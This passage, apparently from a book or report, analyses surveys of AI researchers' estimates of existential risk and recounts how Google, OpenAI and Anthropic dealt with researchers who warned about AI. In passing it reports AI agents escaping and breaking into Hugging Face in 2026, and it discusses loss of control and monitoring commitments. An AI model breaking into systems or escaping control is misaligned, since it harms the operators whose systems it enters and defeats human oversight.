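Surveys can roughly test LeCun's claim that few of his colleagues believe in the doomsday scenarios. In 2023 the median researcher in one survey gave AI a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. In 2024 only 3 percent of researchers in another survey named existential risk as their main worry. Both figures may well be accurate despite the apparent conflict, because the two teams asked different questions. They also reached different people, and most of those they contacted never replied.

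### What researchers said they would do

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked about policy roles more directly than most surveys do. In 2019 they wrote to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 answered. Sixty-eight percent thought safety research should have a higher priority, and 59 percent wanted the field's institutions to review work for possible harm before publication. NeurIPS introduced its impact statements in 2020. Support for some norm of this kind therefore came before the rule, which is consistent with researchers' beliefs having helped to produce it.

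Thirty-one percent of respondents said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents objected much less to other military work, particularly logistics. The campaigns of 2015 to 2019 also singled out autonomous weapons. But respondents risk nothing by threatening to resign in a questionnaire, and few of Google's employees resigned publicly over its Pentagon deal in 2026.

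Zhang and colleagues also asked how much respondents trusted various institutions to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Each institution's score was the average, which can hide disagreement. International and scientific organisations scored high, most Western technology companies scored in the middle, and national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook scored low. In a 2018 survey, however, the American public put the US military among the institutions it trusted most to develop AI, so researchers who lobbied their government could not assume that voters agreed with them about which institutions to trust.

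### One question asked for seven years

Katja Grace, who wrote the essay on slowing AI down, leads the longest series of surveys. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) has almost the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the answers can be compared over time. In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. It paid many of them $50.

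Respondents gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some of them, at random, got a version that mentioned only people's inability to control AI, and others got a version with a limit of 100 years. Everybody also divided 100 percent among possible long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives these medians:

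| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, any AI cause | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| The same, through loss of control | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| The same, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% |

A median of 5 percent means at least half the respondents gave 5 percent or more and at least half gave 5 percent or less. The 2023 mean for "any AI cause" was much higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high answers, which raise a mean but hardly affect a median.

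These medians did not move, which is surprising because the 2022 survey took place before ChatGPT and the 2023 survey came five months after the extinction statement. Respondents also came to expect much faster progress. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 they gave the same odds for 2047. The surveys therefore show no sign that Hinton and Bengio persuaded the field. Perhaps many researchers already thought a disaster unlikely but possible, and the two men came to share that view. It is also possible that people write "5 percent" when they don't want to rule something out, in which case the median could stay the same even if opinions changed considerably. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

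The share of surveyed AI researchers who thought society should give safety research a higher priority rose from about half in AI Impacts' 2016 survey to 68 percent in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey. It was about 70 percent in AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys. Nearly all of the increase came before 2020, too early for ChatGPT or the famous warnings to have caused it. The samples differ somewhat, but probably not enough to produce a rise of that size.

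### How much do the numbers mean?

People answer questions about probability inconsistently. A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than one caused by AI in any way, yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. (Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves.) Respondents in 2023 also gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2116. The 69-year gap is even stranger, because a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job.

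Wording does not always have such effects. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2024 survey in which some people estimated the probability that an AI system would have subjective experience by a given year, while others estimated the year by which that probability would reach a given level. The answers to the two versions did not differ significantly. AI researchers' median estimate was 1 percent for 2024 and 25 percent for 2034.

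A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues is more troubling for AI Impacts. It gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given with the usual wording. AI Impacts replies that somebody who means 0.0001 percent would naturally write 0 or 1 rather than 5, and that many respondents gave 10 percent or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way to express a tiny number. This is a fair answer, but it shows only that respondents meant something larger than one in a million, not that they could tell 5 percent from 2 percent.

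The survey's critics have also attacked its purpose. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connected AI Impacts with effective altruism and repeated the objection that speculation about the future distracts from present harms. AI Impacts answers that funding was easy to find, so it had little reason to please anyone, and that it spent much of the money on payments meant to reduce bias in the sample. Half of the respondents also considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. Its better argument comes from Grace, who does not consider the figures reliable forecasts but thinks even rough ones refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

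The question covered both extinction and "permanent and severe disempowerment," so a newspaper that reports a 5 percent chance of extinction leaves out disempowerment. People could survive disempowerment, and some respondents wrote in outcomes in which they do. The figures therefore don't show how likely respondents thought extinction alone was.

### Why 3 percent does not mean that 97 percent see no danger

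In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) rejected the practice of asking researchers for probabilities, arguing that it treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. The team, from University College London (UCL), emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint server between 2020 and early 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and they analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries.

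Eighty-seven percent thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent thought there were more benefits, 33 percent thought the two were roughly equal, and 9 percent thought there were more risks. The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. The answers ranged from "Nothing, it's just a software" to "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", and about 3 percent concerned existential risk.

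The UCL team's survey does not suggest that AI researchers are unconcerned about existential risk, although a shorter article by team member Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". A medical imaging researcher filling in several questionnaires could say that her main worry is fake videos at election time, which the UCL team would file under misinformation. She could also put the probability that AI will cause extinction or something similar at 5 percent, which is AI Impacts' median. She might want more safety research, mainly to learn why her own models fail, and think that AI will do more good than harm. These answers are consistent, but one headline could describe her as unconcerned about existential risk and another as fearing it.

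The UCL results show that researchers can see a harm as a danger without naming it as their main worry. Misinformation was the main worry in only 9 percent of answers, but when the same people could tick as many harms as they liked, disinformation was among the three they chose most often. Jobs were the main worry in 7 percent of answers, and even the largest category, deliberate malicious use, accounted for only 11 percent.

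The result also depends on how the team divided the categories. It counted existential risk separately from alignment and control (4 percent), advanced AI (2 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and disempowerment (1 percent), although a person who worries about one of these often has the others in mind. Together the five categories come to at most 12 percent, because the team could put an answer in more than one. A group of that size would be the largest on the list and four times the figure for existential risk alone, but still a small minority.

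Many researchers seem to see a serious danger without ranking it first. According to Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), between 38 and 51 percent of AI Impacts' respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If both samples were typical of the field, and even if everyone in the 3 percent were among these people, at least a third of all researchers would give a catastrophe that high a probability and still worry most about something else. In the same survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad one.

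The UCL figure still shows that researchers who want to talk about AI's dangers mostly want to talk about how people will use it. A legislator who heard only from Hinton and Bengio would not know this. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. That conclusion is harder to reconcile with their finding that 51 percent agreed artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and only 24 percent disagreed. However, the team did not define AGI, so some who agreed may have meant something fairly modest.

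### Responsibility and the public

The UCL survey is more useful on responsibility, which few other teams have asked about. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. But nearly a quarter of the worries that respondents wrote down were about misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which puts the fault with users. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for research and society answers for what people do with it. In 1982, Gieryn described scientists drawing much the same boundary. Some researchers probably hold both developers and users responsible.

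*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's first report on the survey, found that AI researchers tended to have a "deficit model" of the public, meaning that they attributed people's wariness to ignorance. They wanted to involve the public "downstream", once a technology exists, rather than "upstream", when people decide what to build. Researchers also thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. They wanted AI to reflect human values but paid little attention to social science. Those in universities and companies agreed to a similar extent that computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks. A field with these views will supply experts to a government committee more readily than it will accept a data labeller or a schoolteacher as a member.

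On some questions, researchers wanted limits on their own industry. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Forty-seven percent of academics and 43 percent of industry researchers wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission, even though the industry researchers' employers would have to pay for it or go without the material. By Jacobs's test, the industry researchers' answer is good evidence of a sincere belief. A majority of researchers also thought the technology industry had too much say over AI research priorities.

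In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American AI experts, 56 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, as did 58 percent of the public. But experts were much more hopeful than the public that AI would be good for the country. The typical expert was therefore an optimist who wanted more regulation, a combination that is rare among the famous participants in the debate. The AI100 panel's warning against regulating AI in general had not turned experts against regulation itself, though Pew didn't ask whether they preferred general rules or separate rules for each sector.

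Bao and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They surveyed 2,352 scientists who had published on AI and used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group of scientists, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public. This attitude differs from both Bengio's alarm and LeCun's calm. Another 21 percent of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4 percent of the public. About 10 percent of the scientists were sceptical, compared with 25 percent of the public.

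### Why researchers disagree

Severin Field, then at the University of Louisville, studied how worried researchers differ from unworried ones. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 answered. Their views clustered around seeing AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may not be able to control. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument Hinton made about sub-goals in 2023. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

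Field took this as a reason to explain the arguments better. He may be right, since researchers cannot have rejected an argument they have never encountered. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject, so familiarity could be a result of worry as much as a cause. LeCun knows the argument about sub-goals, but it has not persuaded him.

Expectations about progress explain part of the disagreement. In the UCL survey, 5 percent of those who thought AGI inevitable worried mainly about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. The sceptics about AGI were five times as likely as the believers to give hype as their main worry. The believers were also more likely than the sceptics to want AI developed as fast as possible, so expecting AGI can make people more enthusiastic as well as more afraid. In a 2025 survey of 475 people for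 a panel of the AAAI, whose earlier panel Horvitz and Selman chaired, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. If most researchers believed this, it would help explain why they were relatively calm about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* separates the question of how fast AI will progress from how dangerous it would be at each pace. The institute asked its expert panel about the risk of catastrophes that kill at least 10 percent of the world's population, first if AI progressed slowly and then if it progressed rapidly. The panel put the risk from AI about five times as high in the rapid case, mainly because governments and society would have less time to adapt. Two experts could therefore agree on the risk in each case and still give very different overall estimates, because they disagree about how likely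 rapid progress is.

The institute also asked panel members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled its rapid scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as the scenario's probability. Critics pointed out that predicting how people will vote is different from estimating how likely the scenario is, and the institute corrected the wording of its report.

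### Who did not answer

Most of the researchers who received these surveys ignored them:

| Survey | Invited | Responses analysed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 3,030 | 524 | 17% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 14% |
| Field, 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |

The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6 percent for its survey, while AI Impacts puts that rate at 4 percent and compares it with 15 percent for its own survey. The UCL figure counts the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished, and the team left out about a fifth of those. AI Impacts' 15 percent also counts everyone who answered anything, so it should be compared with UCL's 7.6 percent, which makes AI Impacts' response rate about twice as high rather than about four times.

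A low response rate is harmless if the people who reply think like those who don't. But if researchers who favour a proposal are twice as likely to reply as those who oppose it, and a share *p* of the whole field is in favour, the share among the replies will be 2*p*/(1 + *p*). With that bias, the 68 percent of replies in favour of giving safety research a higher priority would correspond to about 52 percent of the field, still a majority. The 59 percent in favour of pre-publication review would correspond to only 42 percent. Nobody knows whether the difference in reply rates was that large.

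AI Impacts has done the most to find out what AI researchers believe. The invitation to its 2023 survey described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95 percent of the people who began the survey reached the last page, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10 percent of respondents had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought little or hardly at all about the subject also gave a median answer of 5 percent to the extinction questions. This is strong evidence that the result was not produced by people already committed to worrying about AI. It also means that the typical figure comes partly from people who had barely considered the question. Women were less likely to reply and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely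 to reply, but they were more worried than average.

A self-selected sample can be much more misleading. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of AI Impacts' question. Before the event, the median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are clearly not representative of any wider group.

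The underrepresented group that matters most for safety norms is the staff of frontier AI companies, who build the most capable models. Survey organisers usually find researchers through published papers, and these companies increasingly discourage publishing. In the UCL sample, 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23 percent included civil servants and employees of every kind of company. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 specialists in AI risk, only nine of whom said they worked for a frontier company. According to MIT Sloan, the specialists answered anonymously over three rounds in late 2025, so fear of an employer should not have kept many from taking part.

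For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven who worked for frontier companies and four who had left them. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems to themselves, out of public view. Almost all favoured rules requiring companies to disclose more, but they were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers if a company crossed them.

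These interviews can't show what percentage of the field holds each view. The team invited 182 people, looked for those who had already written or thought about self-improving AI, and found ten of its participants through personal networks, including a training programme for safety researchers. Still, the difference between academics and company staff suggests that a survey of mostly university researchers understates how much change the people building the models expect. Such a survey doesn't necessarily understate their worry, since researchers in companies were more likely than the others in the UCL survey to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

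### Are the famous researchers typical?

LeCun was right about his colleagues if believing in a scenario means expecting AI to wipe out humanity, since few researchers give that a probability above one half. But he was wrong if it means thinking the danger is large enough to take seriously. The median answer of 5 percent is half a million times higher than Ng's illustrative estimate of 1 in 10 million, and is closer to Hinton's and Bengio's fears.

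Hinton and Bengio are also unusual in how high they rank the danger among AI's problems. Gebru and her co-authors, who wanted attention for harms that people already suffer, have worries closer to those of most researchers but do not share their optimism. Eminent researchers are not necessarily more alarmed than others. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. On average, respondents gave a chance of about one in three that machines with human-level abilities would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, but the most-cited AI authors in the poll gave only about one in five. The other respondents came largely from conferences on the theory of AI and on AGI, and had presumably chosen the subject because they thought it important.

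The well-known researchers who warned about AI probably differed most from the rest of the field in what they asked for. In 2023, the year of the pause letter, respondents to the AI Impacts survey disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. In the 2025 AAAI survey, about 70 percent of respondents opposed halting AGI research until there was a way to control AGI fully. Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published in November, describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

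A person can oppose a halt and support a slowdown, and a total for "slowing or stopping" doesn't show how many want each, so these figures shouldn't be read as a simple reversal. Field asked a better question in his 2025 survey. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) shows, he let people choose between never building AGI, building it eventually but not soon, building it soon but not as fast as possible, and building it as fast as possible. Putting that question to the same kind of sample every year would make it much easier to tell whether researchers are changing their minds or only answering different questions.

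There is nothing comparable for company staff, though 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, asking for the means to slow automated AI development. The signatures show that many staff hold this view and are willing to say so under their own names, but not what their colleagues who didn't sign believe. Some of those colleagues may have kept quiet because of how they expected their employer to react.

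## How did AI companies respond when their researchers spoke out?

Google and OpenAI have each parted with researchers after disputes over what the researchers wrote or whom they told, and in the autumn of 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI resigned with public warnings. The companies usually said that a researcher had broken a procedure, mishandled a document or resigned, and almost never that they objected to a warning. These explanations may sometimes have been true, which makes the cases hard to judge from outside.

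### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. They thought their job included publishing research on the harms of AI, even the kind of AI Google sold. In 2020 they and their co-authors wrote "Stochastic Parrots", which criticised large language models for the energy they consume, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and how easily readers mistake their fluent output for understanding.

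That November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal women's group to complain about the company's diversity efforts. In early December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran the company's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that its authors had sent it for internal review one day before the deadline instead of two weeks.

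Even if Dean was right on both points, that would not explain the outcome. Peer reviewers routinely ask authors to add missing references, and the conference accepted the paper. Reuters reported that same month that Google had added an extra review for sensitive topics. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying topics such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. In one case, a senior manager told authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Google evidently used this pre-publication review to guard against harm to itself as well as other harms.

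Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter in Gebru's support. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell as well, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Managers also promised a clearer review process for research and new procedures for sensitive departures. The protest changed some rules, but neither woman got her job back. A similar number of signatures had helped end Project Maven in 2018, when employees wanted Google to give up one contract. Managers may have found it harder to concede what employees wanted in 2020, which was a say over what Google's researchers could publish.

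### OpenAI's exit terms

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares in the company's profits that they had already earned. For many people, this equity was worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

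In Hirschman's terms, these agreements penalized voice after exit, when a former employee no longer has a manager to fear and could otherwise speak most freely. They did little to discourage exit itself. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then found his signature on documents that gave the company the power to cancel equity. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not take away their vested equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism. Of all the company rules in these cases, this one changed fastest and most clearly. The demand was easy to meet, and hardly anybody would defend the old terms in public.

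Meanwhile Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control future superhuman systems, had resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He had thought his job included preparing for systems OpenAI had not built yet, and that the company had promised him the resources to do it. Altman agreed publicly that there was much more to do. OpenAI broke up the team and set up a board committee on safety and security. Altman sat on the committee until that September.

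Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. His account comes from one side of a bitter dispute, but it resembles what Google researchers had described four years earlier.

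### Four requests

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary protection for whistleblowers covers illegal acts, whereas many of the dangers that worried them broke no law. They asked companies for four commitments:

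1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money that people have earned.
2. Staff should have an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies should support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
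4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

The fourth request was by far the most demanding, because it would let an employee decide when the internal process had failed. Few companies in any industry would agree to that. The signers tried to limit it by accepting that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed.

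Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI called rigorous debate crucial and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and new safety committee. A hotline partly meets the second request, but a report that stays inside the company is of little use to someone whose complaint is about its leaders. Soon after, in a letter posted by Senator Schatz's office, senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and asked whether it followed such policies itself. That October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns.

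Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for calling the company reckless without giving many details. The lack of detail weakened the letter as evidence about OpenAI, but the signers were asking for permission to disclose confidential information, so they could hardly disclose it in the letter.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, did give details. After a security incident, he had shared with the board a memo he had written arguing that the company protected its secrets poorly from foreign spies. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the personnel department gave him an official warning for this. The main official reason for his dismissal was that he had leaked a document of ideas about safety to outside researchers. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his departure.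 Outsiders could not check either version, and much the same was true of the dismissals of 2026.

The relaxed exit terms made a difference later. Fortune reported that in 2025 former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter and a court brief opposing the company's plan to free itself from its non-profit parent's control. Under the old agreements, some of them might have risked their savings by signing.

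### Leaving in order to publish

Miles Brundage, who had written about AI policy since 2016 and helped run OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, left the company in October 2024. He was its senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, and he thought his job included telling both OpenAI and the world how unprepared they were. He said he left because he wanted to work on problems that affected the whole industry, thought it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working for it, and had come to find the limits on what he could publish too restrictive. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to do policy research outside industry, and it divided his team's work among other groups.

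Brundage left OpenAI on friendly terms, and nobody accused him of leaking or the company of making threats. His departure is probably better evidence of the ordinary constraints on researchers than the angrier departures are. A company protecting its reputation will check what its staff write about its readiness, and a researcher who wants to write freely about that subject will eventually tire of the checks. Brundage later founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

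In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy, such as lost jobs. Tom Cunningham, one of OpenAI's economists, had left in September, telling colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in a memo that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but also had to build solutions, because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesman defended the team's work as rigorous.

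Kwon had a point, because a company that may put people out of work owes them more than a paper on the subject, but that is no reason to withhold the paper. Suppose a company carries out ten sound studies, five of which find that AI destroys jobs, and publishes only the other five. A minister who reads all the published papers will be misled, even if no researcher wrote a false or slanted sentence. That would be stealth issue advocacy in Pielke's sense. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI went that far. No published rule changed as a result of the complaints. Huxiu's *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), which summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who left the leading companies, mentions one who concluded that research on unemployment was better done outside those companies.

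### Coxon, and two colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026. According to Huxiu, the work at first felt much like other mathematical research, and he supposed he could leave philosophy and strategy to other people. By September he was frightened of the models he expected to train next. He announced his resignation in a seven-post thread, writing that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had grasped it but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly.

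He also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He feared what a company under pressure to race would do later. His departure was therefore more a protest against the company's strategy than a report of wrongdoing, and a hotline or whistleblower rule would have been of little use to him. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, which by Jacobs's test is good evidence that he meant what he said. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too.

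Two senior colleagues then supported Coxon while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, saw this support from current employees as the difference from earlier resignations. A company can describe one departing employee as disgruntled or misinformed, but it can hardly say that about someone who still leads the research.

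Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The company had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflicted. But it had also dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people, but it is hard to attribute any rule change at Anthropic to them, because escapes by AI agents that summer had already put both companies under pressure.

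David Robinson resigned from OpenAI about four weeks later. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, so it was his job to explain to the public how the company had tested each product. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI worked by trial and error, releasing a system and repairing whatever went wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this method "guarantees periodic failures". He thought the failures would grow along with the systems. LeCun had defended the same method in 2023, but Robinson wanted OpenAI to be as rigorous as a nuclear plant.

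OpenAI responded that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That doesn't really address Robinson's complaint, which was about the rush from one launch to the next, not a missing rule. A company can publish a new safeguard the same week as a complaint, but it would take years to show that its culture had changed, and nobody has agreed on how to measure that.

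### Three dismissals and an outside evaluator

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Journal wrote that they had allegedly shared it with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI did not say what the information was or who had received it.

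The three safety researchers OpenAI fired gave their account in a letter to its safety oversight groups and in their own posts, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes. Korbak said that his managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The company replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without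 a high degree of trust.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak did not deny that he had given METR information, and OpenAI did not say that staff must never talk to evaluators. The dispute is over whether he and his colleagues went beyond what the company had authorised, and whether OpenAI would have punished someone less critical of it for the same thing. To judge that, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and how the company treated others who broke the policy. OpenAI may have had good reason to be strict, since an investigation of a break-in will contain details that could help the next intruder, and a company preparing to sell shares has to control what information gets out.

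OpenAI had also made use of METR's independence. METR published a detailed report on 26 August, and on 31 August the company cited METR's assessment in its answer to Representative Casar's questions about the incidents, as a follow-up letter from his office shows. An evaluator's report can reassure Congress only if the evaluator heard things the company would have preferred to leave out. Employees are often the only people who can disclose such things, and those who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs will probably consult a lawyer before answering the evaluator's questions.

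### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In an open letter published on 8 October, Bengio (2026) urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. He conceded that there were real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public does not have. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. As he had in 2023, he admitted to years of wishful thinking about his own work, and he asked readers to reflect honestly on theirs. Those who left could go to LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. He therefore has a stake in whether they leave, though hardly a financial one.

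Hubinger and Marks have mostly made the case for staying by example. Marks wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align advanced AI, only methods that nudge it towards better behaviour. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to work where the most advanced AI is. Staff also fear being replaced by less conscientious people. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described former colleagues who felt this would happen if they stopped, but that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that may be hostile, argued in 2025 that even at a reckless company about ten worried employees could do a lot of good with precautions modest enough for managers to allow.

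The argument about replacement supports staying and bargaining, but not staying quietly. If a successor would do nearly the same work, neither staying nor leaving achieves much. If a successor would be much worse, the researcher is valuable to the company, and a threat to leave should have some influence. Turner hoped to use this leverage at Google when he asked Dean to threaten to resign. The argument also depends on the job. Someone like Coxon, who made models more capable, was speeding up the race by staying, so his departure at worst made no difference. But when a safety researcher leaves, the safety research may stop.

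Hirschman worried about both leaving and staying. The members who care most about an organisation's quality tend to leave first, and they would have complained most effectively. But he also wrote about American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War and did not resign. Each could tell himself that things would be worse without him, while his colleagues came to expect his objections, listened politely and carried on. In a passage that Bengio quotes, Coxon described to TIME a similar "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people put their heads down and try to make their own work safe.

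Experience since the summer suggests that people who leave and people who stay depend on each other. Hubinger's and Marks's support made Coxon's warning much harder to dismiss, and they might not have written so bluntly that week if he had not resigned. Benton left Anthropic for METR because he thought governments would never restrain AI development while the public could not see it, but METR can't see much without help from people inside the companies. If everyone who worried about safety took Bengio's advice to leave, evaluators would lose their best informants, though there would be fewer qualified evaluators if nobody did. His advice is therefore most convincing for people whose managers no longer listen to their warnings, or whose main contribution is to make the next model stronger.

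### Which norms changed?

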